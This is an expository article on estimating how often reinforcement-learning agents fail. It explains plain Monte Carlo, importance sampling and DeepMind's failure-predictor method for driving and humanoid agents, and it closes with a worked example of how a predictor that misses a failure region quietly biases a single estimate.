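# Estimating how often a reinforcement-learning agent fails, using learned failure predictors and importance sampling

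## What is measured, and why random testing is expensive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next action based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network. Training consists of many episodes, each a single run of the task from start to finish, such as one drive along a simulated track or one attempt to stay upright. The training software periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint.

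Before anyone relies on the finished agent, they need to know how often it fails. Its average score is a poor guide, since an agent that falls once in 100,000 attempts scores almost the same as one that never falls. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a paper from DeepMind, splits the randomness of an episode into two parts. The first is the initial condition, x, which the tester can choose, such as the shape of the track or the pose in which a simulated humanoid starts. The second, Z, is everything else that varies, such as noise in the agent's own actions or chance events in the simulator, and the tester neither controls nor observes it. The outcome c(x, Z) is 1 if the episode ends in failure (the car hits a wall, or the humanoid's head drops below 0.7 metres) and 0 otherwise, so a near miss counts the same as a flawless run.

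Write f\*(x) for the chance that the agent fails from the initial condition x, taking all the possible values of Z into account. Some conditions have a high f\*, most have one close to zero. The failure probability p is the average of f\*(x) over the operating distribution P, which describes how often each condition comes up in use:

p = E[c(X, Z)] = E[f\*(X)], with X drawn from P.

The failure probability p therefore depends on both the agent and the distribution P. The same driving agent has a different p on gentle tracks than on twisting ones, so even a very precise estimate under the wrong P is an estimate of the wrong quantity.

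How much the tester controls depends on the test. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes NASA simulations of a collision-avoidance system for small drones. At every time step, the testing software sets disturbances, which are how fast each aircraft turns, climbs and accelerates. In these simulations, P is a distribution over whole sequences of disturbances, and p is an average over those sequences.

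### The cost of plain Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw n episodes at random from P, count the k failures, and report k/n. This is plain Monte Carlo. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1−p)/n). For a rare failure that number is tiny in absolute terms and means little: an error of 0.0001 is excellent if p is 0.1 and hopeless if p is 0.00001. What matters is the error as a fraction of p, which is

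√((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The estimate's relative accuracy depends on the number of failures observed, which is expected to be np, regardless of how many episodes are safe. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and 1% requires about 10,000. Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018) give the 10% rule as n ≈ 100/p, or a hundred billion draws for a one-in-a-billion event.

DeepMind's humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Estimating that rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 11 million episodes, which is more than 36 times the number used to train the agent (under 300,000). In the same project, 8 million test episodes took 231 CPU-days; at that speed, 11 million would take about 318. A laboratory can spread this work over many processors, but it can't do the same with physical machines, so even moderately rare failures take a long time to measure.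 *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for a simulated four-legged robot. At that rate, observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs. The paper's experiments on a real robot arm used 50 trials.

Most test budgets fall well short of 100/p, and then the likely result is no failures at all. As *Safe Start* (2026) points out, the plain estimate of a very small p will more often than not be exactly zero. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent episodes is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). The humanoid agent would pass 110,000 episodes without a fall 37% of the time, and 220,000 episodes 13.5% of the time. (An appendix to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives more than 50% for a run of that second length, 2/p, but the formula printed beside it yields e^(−2), which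 is 13.5%.)

Even if n test episodes produce no failures, they still give an upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance of seeing no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so with 95% confidence the failure probability is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. For the humanoid, 300,000 episodes without a fall would show only that it falls less than once in 100,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would need to drive about 300 million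 miles without causing one. The bound also assumes that episodes are drawn independently from P and that the agent doesn't change during testing, so the count must restart after every retraining.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way of running more tests where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so. The tester draws initial conditions from a proposal distribution Q in place of P, and multiplies each result by an importance weight, w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). If a certain track comes up ten times as often under Q as it does under P, a crash on it counts for a tenth. The estimate is the average of the weighted results:

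p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ, Zᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from Q.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole test its average is p. The proof takes one line (for continuous conditions, read the sums as integrals):

E[p̂] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · f\*(x) = Σ P(x) f\*(x) = p.

Q cancels only where it is above zero, so it must give some probability to every x that can occur under P and from which the agent can fail. This is the support condition. If Q gives zero probability to such an x, failures from that x are left out of the sum, and the estimate comes out too low. Nobody knows in advance where all the failures are, so Owen suggests keeping Q above zero wherever P is, which satisfies the condition whatever the agent does. The proof also assumes that Q is fixed before the tests start, so He et al. freeze their predictor, policies and thresholds before evaluation.

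Nothing in the proof requires Q to be a good guess. A tester can build Q from a failure predictor f, a learned approximation to f\*, and if f is badly wrong but never zero the estimator is still unbiased. The quality of f affects the variance, which for a single weighted result is

Σ P(x)² f\*(x)/Q(x) − p².

The sum divides by Q, so it becomes very large when Q is small where the agent fails at a non-negligible rate. Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the agent crashes on one in a hundred of those tracks and never on any others. Then p is 1 in 10,000, and the number of episodes needed depends on how often the tester picks a hairpin track.

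| Share of tests on hairpin tracks | Weight of each crash | Episodes for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10,000,000 |
| 1% (plain Monte Carlo) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 20,000 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 9,900 |

A proposal that samples hairpins more often than random testing does reduces the amount of testing needed by up to a hundredfold. One that samples them less often requires ten times as much testing as random testing. Most short tests under that proposal contain no crash and give an estimate of zero, while a few contain a crash with a weight of 10 and give an estimate that is far too high. The proposal in the bottom row needs the least testing, but it relies entirely on the agent never crashing on the other 99% of tracks.

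If the initial condition alone determined the outcome, a perfect proposal would draw only failing conditions, in proportion to P. Every weight would then equal p, and a single episode would give the exact answer. In the hairpin example even the best proposal needs thousands of episodes, because 99 hairpin runs in 100 end safely due to randomness the tester cannot control. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with such randomness, the lowest variance comes from a Q proportional to P(x)√f\*(x). The ratio Q(x)/P(x) for a condition from which the agent fails one time in a hundred should therefore be a tenth, rather than a hundredth, of the ratio for a condition from which it always fails.

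When conditions are continuous, the weights may have no upper limit and the variance can be infinite. A common safeguard, called a defensive mixture, is to draw a fixed share α of the tests from P, which keeps every weight at or below 1/α. Weights can also become extreme in long episodes. If the tester alters the disturbance at every step, an episode's weight is the product of the ratios for all its steps. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000, and a hundred ratios of 0.9 multiply to less than 0.00003.

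Testers usually check for lopsided weights with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965, as *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025) recounts, to measure the precision lost through unequal weights. It equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when a single draw outweighs the rest. For the 50 trials on their real robot, He and colleagues report an effective sample size of 12.44.

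Owen estimates the probability that a project of ten tasks with random durations overruns 70 days. Plain sampling gave 2 overruns in 10,000 draws. Owen then tried importance sampling, first with a proposal that multiplied the average length of every task by four. Its 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of only about 4.9, and one draw carried 43% of the total weight. Owen's next proposal lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 draws, it had an effective sample size of about 7,470 and gave an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative standard error near 1%, which showed that the plain-sampling estimate was about six times too high.

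That second proposal cut the variance roughly 1,200-fold although its effective sample size was under 4% of the draws. This is possible because the formula for effective sample size uses only the weights, not which episodes failed. Plain Monte Carlo always has a perfect effective sample size, even when it finds no failures. The derivation also treats the weights as fixed, but each weight and its outcome depend on the same draw. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) examines the formula's assumptions and concludes that it is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation. A low value is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but a high value is weak evidence that p̂ is right. The standard error should be calculated from the spread of the weighted outcomes, as He and colleagues advise.

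### Finding a failure and measuring how common failures are

Much of the testing literature is about finding examples of failure rather than estimating p. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for testing autonomous systems in simulation and separates three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely such disturbance, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two are failure search, and the third is risk estimation. Uesato and colleagues define the goal of risk estimation as relative accuracy, meaning that the estimate should be between p/ρ and pρ, for a chosen factor ρ such as 3, with a stated probability such as 95%.

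Finding one failure quickly and estimating p call for very different tactics. A tester who knew f\* and wanted one failure as soon as possible would run the agent from the single worst initial condition until it failed. This is useless for estimating p because it ignores how rarely that condition occurs and every other condition from which the agent can fail. Estimating p requires a Q that gives enough probability to every kind of failure the agent has.

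An engineer can study a failure found by search and train the agent on it, but the failure is little help in deciding whether to deploy. Because the tester picked the attempts for their difficulty, a search that succeeds on its twentieth attempt is compatible with a p of one in a thousand or one in a billion. The 3/n bound holds for draws from P, so it doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that for agents acting with more autonomy, safe deployment depends on how often rare events occur rather than on whether they can occur.

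Both tasks have the same circular problem. A good proposal requires knowing where the failures lie, but the agent fails too rarely to show this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which deals with language models, notes that the formula for the ideal proposal contains the failure probability the tester is trying to find. Learning f from test results does not solve the problem, because a classifier needs many examples of failure, and 300,000 test episodes of the humanoid, as many as its training took, would supply two or three. By the time a tester had collected a hundred failures to train on, plain Monte Carlo would already have estimated p to within 10%.

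Statisticians have established adaptive methods for this, which improve the proposal Q in rounds. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of cases, shifts Q towards the ones that failed, and repeats. If no case in the first batch fails, the method has nothing to shift Q towards, and Corso and colleagues warn that it may then never reach a good proposal. The usual remedy is to loosen the definition of failure at first, treating perhaps the worst tenth of the batch as failures, and to tighten it each round. That requires a graded score, such as the distance by which two aircraft missed each other. With a binary outcome, all the safe runs score the same, so the method can't pick out a worst tenth. Uesato and colleagues instead collected failures from weaker but related agents, such as earlier checkpoints of the same agent, assuming that these fail more often but in related ways.

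## DeepMind's driving and humanoid agents, 2018

An agent that rarely fails has usually failed many times while learning, and its developers often have a log of those failures. Uesato and colleagues presented a method at a 2018 workshop on security in machine learning that uses such logs to predict where the finished agent will fail, which is called the continuation approach. Their failure predictor, which they call an adversarial value function, scores an initial condition much faster than the simulator runs an episode, so a tester can score thousands of conditions for every one that the agent attempts.

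### The two agents

One agent drove a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, on tracks whose shapes were each defined by 12 numbers. The other agent controlled a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom in the physics simulator MuJoCo and had to stay standing. To collect starting poses for the humanoid, the researchers ran a separately trained agent 100,000 times, discarded the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in failure, and kept the remaining 60 million or so poses. The humanoid's p is therefore the chance that it falls when started from a pose in another agent's successful run. With so many poses, the agent was unlikely to be tested on one it had seen in training.

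Uesato and colleagues wanted failures to be rare, so they made the agents more reliable. They trained the driving agent on sharper bends than it would meet in the test, which cut its failure probability about 20-fold. At test time it took its most likely action instead of choosing one at random according to its probabilities, which roughly halved the remaining failure probability. The humanoid learned partly from 1,000 recorded demonstrations, which brought a further fourfold improvement. Each agent trained for about 270,000 episodes, which took four hours on 100 processors for driving and eight hours on 32 for the humanoid.

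Of the five driving agents in the search experiments, the best crashed on about one track in 2,700 and the worst on one in 200. The five humanoid agents fell once in every 60,000 to 180,000 episodes, which makes them a better test of a method for rare failures.

### A predictor built from training failures

A training log lists the initial condition and outcome of each episode. The policy changed throughout training, so the log mixes results from many different agents. To distinguish them, Uesato and colleagues gave the predictor two inputs besides the initial condition. The first is training progress, the current iteration divided by the total. The second is exploration noise, the random disturbance added to an agent's actions so that it tries new things. Many copies of the humanoid trained at once, with noise ranging from none to a standard deviation of 0.4, and the noisier copies presumably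 added extra falls to the log. To score the finished agent, the tester sets the noise to zero and the progress to that agent's point in training.

The predictor is an ordinary classifier, trained to give high failure probabilities to the episodes that failed and low ones to the rest. The researchers used the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes, leaving out the early part of the agents' training, when they failed very often.

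Uesato and colleagues illustrate why failures by weak agents should be informative about a strong one with a simplified case. Let θ stand for the agent, and suppose that its chance of failing from x is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) h(θ).

Here g(x) measures how hard the initial condition is, and h(θ) measures how fallible the agent is. If a half-trained agent fails a thousand times as often as the finished one overall, it then fails a thousand times as often from every initial condition. Its failures therefore have the same distribution over tracks or poses as the finished agent's, proportional to P(x)g(x). The predictor would learn as much about g from ten thousand falls by weak humanoids as from ten thousand by the finished one, and collecting that many from the finished one would take over a billion episodes.

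The predictor f may still be badly wrong about h for the finished agent, since its training data include few or no failures by that agent. This does no harm if every score is wrong by the same factor. A search uses only the order of the scores, which a common factor leaves unchanged. An estimate uses the scores to build a proposal distribution, and the factor cancels when the tester scales the proposal to add up to 1. A predictor whose scores are all a thousand times too high is therefore as useful as a perfect one. Errors in the relative scores do harm, for example when f scores one kind of pose too low compared with the others.

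Real agents' failures do not factorise so neatly. Training may stop an agent falling from one kind of pose but not from another, and the log then contains many failures that no longer happen. A network that takes both x and θ as input can learn some of these changes, but how well old failures predict new ones has to be tested, as later studies did directly. Weaker agents are not always necessary, even when outcomes are pass-or-fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applied the cross-entropy method to language models whose answers were either right or wrong, and whose errors clustered in part of the input space.

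For driving, the predictor was a small network with four layers of 32 units. The humanoid's log held so few falls by the later, better agents that Uesato and colleagues chose a design that looks up stored examples. A learned layer turns each pose into a point in a 16-dimensional space, in which the network finds the 32 nearest poses from the log. Each neighbour i gets a weight wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/2), where dᵢ is its distance from the new pose. The prediction is

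f(x) = (b + Σ wᵢ over neighbours that failed) / (2b + Σ wᵢ over all neighbours).

The number b is a learned pseudocount, equivalent to adding b imaginary failures and b imaginary safe runs to the real neighbours. If b were 0.01, a pose with 32 very close neighbours, all safe, would score 0.01/32.02, or about 0.0003. If one of the 32 had failed, the score would be about 0.03. A pose far from everything in the log would score close to 0.5, because the real neighbours would have almost no weight. The predictor is therefore cautious by default, since unfamiliar poses get high failure scores, which direct tests to them. The score also never reaches zero, so the proposal built from it meets the support condition.

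The researchers chose the number of neighbours, and the number of layers in the driving network, by checking predictions on held-out training episodes. They did not tune either on the results of the search or estimation experiments, since a real tester would not have such results.

### Searching for a failure

The search algorithm has one setting, the sample size n:

1. Draw n initial conditions from P.
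2. Score them all with f and pick the highest.
3. Run the agent once from that condition.
4. Stop if the agent fails. Otherwise go back to step 1 with new draws.

If the search kept running the single highest-scored condition and the predictor was wrong about it, the search might never find a failure. Instead, each attempt draws n new conditions and runs the one with the highest score, so the condition changes each time. Increasing n makes the search rely more on the predictor and spreads the attempts less widely. Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, without tuning either number.

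They compared this search with random testing and with a replay method, which reruns the agent from the initial conditions that caused failures in training. The table gives the median number of episodes to the first failure across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| | Random testing | Replay of past failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | none found | 5 (3–11) |
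| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 | 33 (19–56) |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Each factor is the median of the five agents' individual ratios, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the numbers in the table. The random-testing figures come from 5 million random episodes per agent. The median humanoid agent fell about 45 times in those episodes, so its figure of 110,000 is uncertain by about 15%, which is small compared with the 3,100-fold reduction.

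A fall every 33 episodes means the humanoid stayed up about 97% of the time from poses that the predictor had ranked worst of 10,000. Some of this is the predictor's error and some is chance within the episode, and the two can't be separated from the counts alone. Relying more heavily on the predictor helped. With n ten times larger, the median fell from 33 episodes to 11 for the humanoid and from 5 to 3 for driving. With n ten times smaller, it rose to 173 for the humanoid and 23 for driving. If the highest scores had mostly been mistakes, a larger n would have made the search worse.

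Counting episodes somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Random testing took 77 hours to produce one humanoid fall, or about 2.5 seconds an episode. At that speed, the guided search's 33 episodes would take under a minute and a half, but the search took six minutes, probably mostly because it scored 10,000 poses before every episode. It was still about 770 times as fast as random testing, or 61 times as fast when the 70 minutes spent training the predictor are included (an appendix gives 50 minutes). For driving, where training the predictor took about five minutes, the method was 27 times as fast.

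In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, DeepMind's summary for a wider audience, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) write that the method detects in minutes failures that would have taken days to uncover. Finding the first humanoid fall took an hour and a quarter, including the time to train the predictor. The tester trains the predictor only once, so each further fall from the same agent takes minutes to find.

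Comparing the predictor with replay shows how much of the predictor's gain came from generalising beyond the logged failures. Uesato and colleagues replayed those failures starting with the least noisy copy of the agent, most recent first. Replay found no failure for any of the five driving agents, and none for one of the five humanoids. The finished agents could handle nearly all the tracks and poses they had failed on before, but they still failed on others they had not met. In the median humanoid case, replay needed about a tenth as many episodes as random testing but 300 times as many as the predictor, which could pick out new poses that resembled the old failures.

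Kohli and colleagues describe a companion project that tested agents navigating three-dimensional mazes. Instead of using a learned predictor, it altered the mazes step by step, keeping changes that lowered the agent's reward. The agents matched human performance on average, but the search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they never reached the goal. Someone choosing test cases by hand would probably have started with complicated mazes.

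### Estimating the failure probability

For risk estimation, the tester draws initial conditions in proportion to P(x)f(x)^α. The exponent α is a setting, unrelated to the mixing share in a defensive mixture. The algorithm uses rejection sampling, a way of drawing from one distribution by filtering draws from another:

1. Draw an initial condition x from P.
2. Accept it with probability f(x)^α. If it is rejected, return to step 1.
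3. Run the agent once from the accepted x. If it fails, add 1/f(x)^α to a running total S.
4. Repeat until the agent has run T episodes.
5. Average f(x)^α over a much larger separate set of draws from P, and call the result Z.
6. Report p̂ = Z·S/T.

The accepted conditions follow the proposal Q(x) = P(x)f(x)^α/Z, so the importance weight P/Q is Z/f(x)^α, which steps 3 and 6 together apply. The tester never needs to know P(x), which would be hard to write down for the driving simulator because it made tracks by placing random waypoints and discarding any track that crossed itself. Rejected draws take only the time needed to score them. The estimate of Z comes from separate draws, so it adds a little variance to p̂ but no bias.

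#### Why the square root

When the outcome is partly random, the best choice of α is ½, provided that f is accurate. The average of a weighted result w(x)c(x, Z) is p under any valid proposal, so the variance is smallest when the average of its square is smallest. The outcome c is 0 or 1 and therefore equal to its own square, which gives

E[(wc)²] = E[w²c] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))² · f\*(x) = Σ P(x)² f\*(x)/Q(x).

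The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ ab)² is at most (Σ a²)(Σ b²), with equality only when the a's are proportional to the b's. Take a = P√f\*/√Q and b = √Q. Since Q adds up to 1,

(Σ P(x)√f\*(x))² ≤ Σ P(x)² f\*(x)/Q(x).

The left side does not contain Q, so it is a lower bound for every proposal. A proposal reaches this bound when P√f\*/√Q is proportional to √Q, which means Q is proportional to P√f\*.

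Suppose the agent fails with probability 0.1 from 0.1% of initial conditions and never fails from the rest. Its overall failure probability p is then 0.0001. The variance of a single plain Monte Carlo result is p(1−p), or about 10⁻⁴. Under the ideal proposal, the variance is (0.001 × √0.1)² − p² = 10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸ = 9 × 10⁻⁸, about 1,100 times smaller. For a relative standard error of 10%, the tester would need 900 episodes instead of about a million.

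In this example every dangerous condition is equally dangerous, so the square root doesn't change the proposal, but it matters when the risk varies. If a tester samples in proportion to f\* itself, so that Q = Pf\*/p, the average square is p times the share of conditions from which the agent can fail. If every condition carries some risk, that is p, so a tester who knew f\* perfectly and used it this way would do no better than plain Monte Carlo. Such a tester would seldom visit the low-risk conditions, and each failure there would carry a very large weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives this proportional formula as the variance-minimising one, which is correct only if a given test case always has the same outcome.

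The square-root rule is older than the DeepMind paper. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Oracle Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, proved a general version, in which the proposal is proportional to P(x) times the square root of the average squared outcome from x. It covers graded outcomes such as the severity of a crash, which Uesato and colleagues left as an open question. Chen and Choe credit the special case of a failure probability to 2015 work by Choe and others on wind turbine reliability. Turbine engineers also control only part of the randomness in their simulations. They can set the wind conditions for a run, but each run then draws more than 8 million random numbers to generate the wind itself, as Cao and Choe (2018) point out in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*.

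The turbine work also considers running the simulator several times under the same conditions, which the DeepMind algorithm does not do. Choe, Lam and Byon (2017), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Stochastic Simulation for Black-box Computer Experiments*, give the best proposal for n runs in total as

Q(x) ∝ P(x) √( f\*(x)(1 − f\*(x))/n + f\*(x)² ).

With n = 1 this is the square-root rule, and as n grows it approaches sampling in proportion to f\*. Most of the repeated runs then go to conditions with a low f\*, where a single outcome is least informative. Choe and colleagues report that this scheme did better than one run per condition in the 2015 experiments. The advantage shrinks when f\* is small everywhere, as it seems to have been for the humanoid.

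Uesato and colleagues left α adjustable because a real predictor is not exact. Setting it to 0 gives plain Monte Carlo. They suggest a value above ½ if the predictor scores too high and below ½ if it scores too low. A lower value reduces the error caused by a danger the predictor misses. For example, if one pose scores a hundredth as high as another, the algorithm accepts it a tenth as often when α is ½, and about a third as often when α is ¼.

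#### What the estimator saved

Uesato and colleagues ran each estimator many times and counted how often its estimate of the failure probability p fell outside the range from p/3 to 3p. To keep that below 5% for the driving agent, plain Monte Carlo needed 11,000 episodes and the predictor-guided estimator needed 750, between 14 and 15 times fewer. For the humanoid, they needed 510,000 and 15,000, a 34-fold difference. The guided estimator also did better when the required accuracy was within a factor of 2 or 5, so its advantage does not depend on the choice of 3.

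Estimating a failure rate to within a factor of 3 is a loose standard. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, 510,000 random episodes produce fewer than five falls on average, and any count from 2 to 13 meets that standard. With so few failures, a longer test can be less reliable. A single failure gives an estimate within a factor of 3 only if the expected number of failures is three or less, so the chance of a bad estimate jumps from about 5% to 20% as the expected number rises past three. This is why the published curves for plain Monte Carlo are jagged.

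The savings were far smaller for estimation than for search, chiefly because an estimate also depends on the many conditions that are each only slightly risky. Suppose that 0.1% of conditions lead to failure with probability 0.05, and the rest with probability 0.00005. Each group contributes half of p, which is again about 0.0001. A search that samples only the dangerous group finds a failure in 20 episodes on average instead of 10,000, a 500-fold saving. But even with a perfect predictor, the best possible proposal for estimation reduces the variance by a factor of only 1.9, because half of all failures come from ordinary conditions, and nothing distinguishes the ordinary conditions that will lead to failure from those that won't. How the humanoid's risk was spread across conditions is unknown.

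Uesato and colleagues are more guarded about estimation than about search because their estimator is efficient only if the predictor has good coverage, meaning that it misses no important kind of failure. Choe and colleagues proved that the variance of their closely related estimator is finite if the average of f\*(x)/f(x) over P is finite, so the danger comes from scores that are far too low.

As a fallback, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo in parallel, so that if the predictor turns out to be useless, the tester has run at most about twice as many episodes as plain testing alone would have needed. The fallback is less helpful in a short test. If the tester ran 15,000 random episodes alongside 15,000 guided ones, the humanoid would have only a 13% chance of falling even once in the random half. Those episodes would therefore seldom expose a class of failures that the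 guided half had missed, unless the tester ran as many of them as plain Monte Carlo needs. Later work builds the safeguard into the proposal, as He and colleagues do with a defensive mixture.

The episode counts also leave out the work of training the predictor and producing the training log. Training the predictor matters less here than in search, because 15,000 humanoid episodes at 2.5 seconds each already take over ten hours. Adding 70 minutes for training reduces the speedup only from 34-fold to about 30-fold. Producing the log takes much more work. Developers who have just trained the agent already have one, but an outside tester who receives only the finished policy would have to train a similar agent to produce it. If the humanoid's roughly 275,000 training episodes are included, the guided estimate takes about 290,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for plain Monte Carlo, a reduction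 of less than half. For the driving agent, producing a log would take about 25 times as much work as plain Monte Carlo.

To show that the method worked, the researchers needed the true failure probabilities, which they could get only by plain Monte Carlo. At the speed they reported, the 25 million random episodes behind the humanoid search results would take about 720 CPU-days. Testers who use the method to avoid that computation have no such reference to check their answer against.

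### Choosing among fifty checkpoints

An estimate that needs fewer episodes also helps in deciding which version of an agent to keep. Uesato and colleagues took 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent, evenly spaced over its training, and estimated the failure probability of each with the same number of episodes. They then picked the checkpoint with the lowest estimate. They did this five times with plain Monte Carlo and five times with the predictor. The median choice by plain Monte Carlo fell once in 30,000 episodes, and the median choice with the predictor once in 100,000. All five choices made with the predictor were more reliable than any of the five made with plain Monte Carlo.

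The last checkpoint fell once in 50,000 episodes, so simply keeping it would have been better than the median choice by plain Monte Carlo. Plain Monte Carlo did badly because it often gave the good checkpoints the same estimate. With 10,000 episodes each, for example, a checkpoint that falls once in 30,000 shows no falls 72% of the time. Many checkpoints then tie at zero, and the choice among them is arbitrary. The predictor-based estimates quickly ruled out the worst checkpoints. Uesato and colleagues used the same procedure to choose which version of each humanoid to test in the search experiments, so those agents were harder to make fall than the final checkpoints would have been.

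Reliability did not rise steadily over training, although average reward usually does. Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that almost never falls during training gets almost no signal about falling. Further training keeps improving whatever the reward measures often, while the rate of rare failures drifts up or down.

Some of the apparent drift may be chance. The researchers measured each checkpoint's failure rate over 160,000 random episodes. An agent that falls once in 100,000 episodes would be expected to fall only once or twice in that many. Two checkpoints never fell, and the researchers recorded their rate as one in 160,000. But if all 50 checkpoints had a true failure rate of one in 50,000, about two would be expected to show no falls. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements are noisy, and that even a perfect selection method might not pick the checkpoint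 with the lowest measured rate. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the ranking of individual checkpoints, though its five repetitions all used the same 50 measurements.

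## How an estimate goes wrong when the predictor misses a kind of failure

DeepMind's guided estimator is unbiased as long as the predictor's scores are never zero. This means its estimates are correct on average over many tests, but a tester usually runs only one. If the predictor has missed a kind of failure, that one estimate will probably be too low, and nothing in the results will show that it is.

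### One dangerous region found, another missed

Suppose that an agent can fail from two regions of initial conditions, A and B. Each makes up 0.1% of the operating distribution P, and from either one the agent fails 5% of the time. It never fails from anywhere else, so

p = 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴.

The training log happens to contain failures from A but none from B, so the predictor scores A at 0.25 and everything else, including B, at 10⁻⁶. The tester runs 1,000 episodes, sampling in proportion to P(x)√f(x). The square roots of the two scores are 0.5 and 0.001, and their average over P is about 0.0015. This gives the following proposal.

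| | Region A | Region B | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of P | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Share of Q | 33.4% | 0.067% | 66.6% |
| Importance weight | 0.003 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected runs in 1,000 | 334 | 0.67 | 666 |
| Expected failures in 1,000 | 16.7 | 0.033 | 0 |

About 17 runs from A fail. Each adds 0.003/1,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁶, to the estimate. Together they add 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the correct figure for A alone. The chance of seeing no failure from B is e^(−0.033), or about 97%, and in that case the tester reports half the true failure probability. The standard error, calculated from the spread of the weighted outcomes, is about 24% of the estimate. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, which excludes the true value.

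In the other 3% of tests, a run from B fails. That one failure adds 1.5/1,000, or 1.5 × 10⁻³, and the estimate comes out about 15 times too high. Averaged over many tests, the two cases balance:

5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.033 × 1.5 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

The estimator is unbiased, yet hardly any single test gives an answer close to p.

The predictor reduces the variance by only about a quarter. By the variance formula, region A contributes 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the variance of a single weighted result and region B contributes 7.5 × 10⁻⁵, compared with a total of 10⁻⁴ for plain Monte Carlo. The true relative standard error of the 1,000-run test is therefore about 270%, not 24%. Reaching 10% would take 750,000 runs, compared with a million for plain Monte Carlo.

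A somewhat longer test can be more misleading than a short one. After 10,000 runs, the tester has about 167 failures from A and an apparent relative error below 8%, but there is still a 72% chance that no run from B has failed.

### Why the usual checks pass

The effective sample size in this example is 668 out of 1,000, which most testers would consider excellent. Nearly all of that comes from safe runs outside A, which all have a weight of 1.5. A more careful tester might calculate the effective sample size from the failures alone, since only failures contribute to the estimate. The 17 failures from A have equal weights, so the result is 17 out of 17.

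When a run from B does fail, it carries 97% of the total weight, and the effective sample size of the failures drops to about 1.07. The check therefore flags the 3% of tests that include a failure from B and passes the other 97%, whose estimates leave B's failures out.

The empirical variance has the same weakness, because the tester calculates it from the observed results, and 99.8% of the true variance comes from a failure that has probably not occurred. Owen warns that importance sampling can even give infinite variance, but the variance calculated from a finite sample is always finite. Repeating the test helps little, because there is a 72% chance that ten independent tests of 1,000 runs all miss B, and their close agreement would then look like confirmation.

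### Dominating points

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of hidden underestimate can occur even in a simple setting, where P is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), possibly in many dimensions, and the initial condition alone determines whether the system fails.

A natural proposal, a copy of P centred on the most likely failure, makes failures common but can still give an enormous variance if other failures lie in a different direction. The standard theory therefore divides the failures into groups. It rescales the space so that P is equally wide in every direction, then places a flat boundary through a failure point a, at right angles to the line from the centre of P to a. Every failure on the far side of the boundary is less likely than a, and a proposal centred on a gives it a small weight. If some failures lie on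 the near side, the tester needs a second point to cover them, and so on. The points in the smallest set that covers every failure are called dominating points.

Under the theory's conditions, a proposal that mixes bell curves centred on all the dominating points needs a number of runs that grows only as a power of log(1/p), whereas plain Monte Carlo needs a number proportional to 1/p. This guarantee no longer holds if the mixture leaves out a dominating point.

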